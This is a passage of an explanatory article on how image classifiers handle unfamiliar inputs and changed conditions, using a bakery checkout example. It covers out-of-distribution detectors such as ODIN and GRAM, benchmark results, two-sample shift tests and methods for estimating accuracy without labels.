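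Many of these methods lower two quantities together, the error on the training pictures and a penalty for features that differ between sources. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers a possible explanation for their results: the compromise may leave too much training error, which hurts accuracy on both familiar and new sources. It proposes lowering the penalty only where this doesn't raise the training error.

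In October 2025, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) still reported that no current method had shown a significant improvement over ordinary training. This conclusion was based on earlier comparisons, including the one from 2020, rather than a new one. CLIP's success on drawings came largely from the drawings in its training data, so the clearest progress on unfamiliar styles has also come from data.

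### Declining to answer

A classifier can't name a custard tart that isn't on its fixed list, but a developer can add a detector that withholds the label and leaves the decision to a person, as BakeryScan leaves it to the cashier. Hendrycks and Gimpel described the simplest such detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). It flags a photograph if the model's confidence is below a chosen threshold. This maximum-confidence baseline works to the extent that confidence is higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones or unfamiliar inputs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel found is usually the case. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the baseline as hard to beat.

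Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the measure that the dermatology and X-ray studies called AUC. For detectors, it is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar photograph gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Suppose the bakery model's confidence is 99%, 95% and 70% on three croissants, and 90% and 60% on two custard tarts. The croissant scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a croissant and a tart, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. To use a detector, a shop also has to set a threshold.

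Early results for newer detectors of unfamiliar pictures were promising. In one 2017 test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the baseline detector mistook 34.7% of unfamiliar ones for familiar. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* reduced this to 4.3% with a method called ODIN.

### New categories or just new-looking pictures

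In tests like these, the unfamiliar pictures often came from a different collection, so a detector could do well by picking up a difference in style, without being any better at detecting new kinds of object. For *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a test with little difference in style. It has 31,807 pictures in 637 categories, taken from the larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 categories belong to. They left out categories that overlapped with the familiar ones or looked too much like them, such as violas, which resemble ImageNet's violins.

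Researchers tested nine detectors for images of new categories on 13 networks. On an older test with pictures from another source, the baseline had an AUROC of 84.6% and the best newer detector had 90.1%. On the new test, the baseline scored 79.8% and that detector scored 79.5%. The best result on the new test was 80.7%, so several years of work had improved detection of new categories by less than one point.

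The newer detectors reacted strongly to changes that don't affect the label. In one example, researchers zoomed in on a picture of an ostrich, and the network's confidence that it was an ostrich fell only from almost 100% to 98%. One newer detector had scored the original picture as more familiar than 99% of the pictures of new categories, but it scored the zoomed picture as more familiar than only 61% of them.

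Yang and colleagues also asked the detectors to separate new categories from drawings and other renditions of familiar objects. All nine scored below 50%, meaning they more often rated the familiar object as less familiar than the new one. The baseline scored 48.0%, and the newer detectors scored between 35.0% and 46.2%. In a bakery with yellow lamps, such a detector might flag familiar croissants more readily than custard tarts.

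A shop may care more about catching a wrong answer than about why it is wrong. When Yang and colleagues also required detectors to flag familiar objects that the model had mislabelled, the baseline beat every newer detector in all five of their comparisons.

### Food on a sorting machine

A more recent test resembles the bakery's till more closely. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed nuts, grains, beans and other small items as they fell through an industrial sorting machine, in the same light and against the same blue background. They collected more than 3.1 million pictures in 444 categories. Their classifiers, trained on four tasks that ranged from 7 kinds of almond product to 324 kinds of food, were between 93% and 96% accurate on held-out pictures. They then tested 22 detectors on foods left out of training, on non-food items such as glass and stones,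 and on pictures from unrelated collections.

The next table gives the share of new items that three detectors caught, averaged over the four tasks and two types of network. The threshold determines how many familiar items a detector flags by mistake.

| Detector | New foods, 5% of familiar items flagged | New foods, 1% flagged | Non-food items, 5% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 64% | 45% | 80% |
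| ODIN | 52% | 34% | 69% |
| Maximum confidence | 31% | 12% | 39% |

GRAM, the best of the 22 detectors, checks whether the features that occur together inside the network match the combinations in the training pictures. Here it clearly beat the baseline, unlike the newer detectors that Yang and colleagues tested on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues think this is because their pictures are uniform, so a network trained on them forms more regular features. If so, this kind of detector should also work well with a camera fixed above a plain tray. The ranking changed with the pictures, which fits the earlier theoretical result that no single detector can work everywhere.

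Even GRAM missed more than a third of the new foods. Some of its errors are easy to understand, such as accepting 93% of rye flakes as almond products. But it also accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts. ODIN, which had missed 4.3% of unfamiliar pictures in the 2017 test, missed 48% of the new foods. Much of this is hard to see from the AUROC figures. The baseline had a respectable AUROC of 79.9% on new foods but missed 69% of them.

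### The bakery's detector

In the bakery's new shops, 40 of every 1,000 items belong to unseen categories. Suppose the owner installs a detector that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 960 items:

0.80 × 40 = 32 new items flagged

0.05 × 960 = 48 known items flagged

The cashier gets 80 questions, of which 32 concern new products, and the other 8 new items go through under a wrong name. The assumed 80% is optimistic, since GRAM caught 64% of new foods at the same rate of false alarms. With the rates from the sorting machine, the numbers would be:

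| Detector | New items caught | New items missed | Known items flagged | Questions to the cashier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 32 | 8 | 48 | 80 |
| GRAM | 26 | 14 | 48 | 74 |
| Maximum confidence | 12 | 28 | 48 | 60 |

Without a detector, the model makes 73 errors in 1,000 items, 40 on new products and 33 on known ones. The assumed detector would reduce this to 41, or fewer if some of the 48 known items it flags are among the 33 the model gets wrong. Items in both groups would probably include some straight croissants, so some false alarms would let the cashier correct an error.

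The owner could make the cashier's work easier by allowing GRAM to flag only 1% of known items. This would cut false alarms from 48 to about 10, but GRAM would catch 18 of the 40 new items instead of 26.

The questions are also less useful when new items are rare. If only 4 items in 1,000 were new, the assumed detector would catch about 3 of them and wrongly flag about 50 known ones. Only about one question in 17 would concern a new product, and a busy cashier might start confirming the model's suggestion without looking.

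The kind of error that leads to a wrong price at the bakery could lead to a wrong diagnosis in medicine. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), from a project at Google, describes a classifier that recognizes 26 skin conditions, including acne, eczema, psoriasis and melanoma, but patients can have many others. The researchers checked their detector on unfamiliar conditions that included impetigo and cellulitis, bacterial infections that need treatment.

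Real conditions missing from the classifier's training data make a more relevant test than unrelated pictures. The bakery could likewise leave five of its 20 products out of training, see how many of them the detector flags, and set the threshold accordingly. The detection rate would hold for future products only if they differed from the known ones about as much as those five did.

### Noticing a change at the till

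A two-sample test compares two batches of photographs, whereas a detector judges one photograph at a time. The test can reveal an overall change even if no single photograph looks odd. It calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both batches came from the same distribution.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains more than 150,000 numbers, too many to compare directly with those of other photographs. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of reducing that number, using several datasets altered by changes of different kinds and sizes. The approach that worked best ran a batch of original images and a batch of changed ones through an already trained classifier, then tested whether its outputs differed between the two.

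For a simplified version, suppose the bakery model's confidence is below 70% on 40 of its 2,000 held-out photographs, or 2%. In the first 500 photographs from a new shop, it is below 70% on 30, or 6%. If nothing had changed, the standard error of the difference between these shares would be

√(0.028 × 0.972 × (1/2,000 + 1/500)) = 0.0082

where 0.028 is the share in both batches combined. The observed difference of 0.04 is almost five times as large. Chance would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 comparisons, so the owner can be confident that something is different about the new shop, without anyone having labelled a single photograph.

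The test doesn't show whether the difference matters. More mince pies in December could trigger it while the model labels every pie correctly. With 100,000 photographs in each batch, it would pick up a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, which the owner might not care about. But small batches usually miss rare pastries. A test on the model's outputs could also miss a new product that the model confidently labels as an old one, because the outputs would look normal apart from a few extra sales of the old product.

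Rabanser and colleagues found that a second classifier helps developers judge whether a change is harmful. The developer trains it to tell old photographs from new ones, much as Ben-David and colleagues did to estimate how much data from two places differ. The photographs it most confidently assigns to the new shop are the most typical of the change. If these show custard tarts, the owner has a problem, but if they show blue trays, the model may still be working well.

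### Predicting accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate the model's accuracy in the new place, again without labels. One uses a confidence cut-off. At the bakery, the model labels 99.0% of the held-out photographs correctly, so the developer would choose a cut-off that the model's confidence exceeds on 99.0% of them. If its confidence exceeds the cut-off on 96% of the photographs from the new shop, the predicted accuracy there is 96%. The prediction will be too high if the model is confident about its wrong answers, as it may be with tarts.

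In *ODP-Bench*, Yu and colleagues tested ten such methods on 29 datasets, 27 of them made of images, using 1,444 trained models. They measured whether each method put the models in the right order of accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means that the order is exactly right, 0 that it is unrelated to the true one, and −1 that it is reversed. They called a method effective on a dataset if it scored above 0.7. The table shows the cut-off method and the method based on how often two networks agree:

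| Test pictures | Confidence cut-off | Agreement | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur and similar damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Wildlife cameras at new locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Chest X-rays of women with disease | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

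The methods did best on artificially damaged pictures, which earlier studies had used most often to test them. They did badly on pictures from new camera locations and on groups of people or birds that go against the usual pattern in the training data. At the new hospital, the agreement method tended to rank the worse models higher. The method relies on a linear relationship between accuracy on old and new data, and Miller and colleagues had found no reliable one for those tissue images.

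Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on groups to overconfidence. Networks trained on celebrity faces link blond hair with women, so they confidently label blond men as not blond, and a method that relies on confidence counts those errors as correct answers. To check that small groups were not themselves the problem, the researchers applied five of the methods to single categories of a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, which had no such shortcut. The average correlation in this test was between 0.64 and 0.79.

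Even from a perfect rank correlation, the bakery's owner would learn only which of several models is best in the new shop, not how often it is right. The owner can measure that more directly with labels. If the staff labelled 300 random photographs from the new till and the model was right on about 93% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out an accuracy of 99.0%, and the estimate doesn't depend on the model's confidence.
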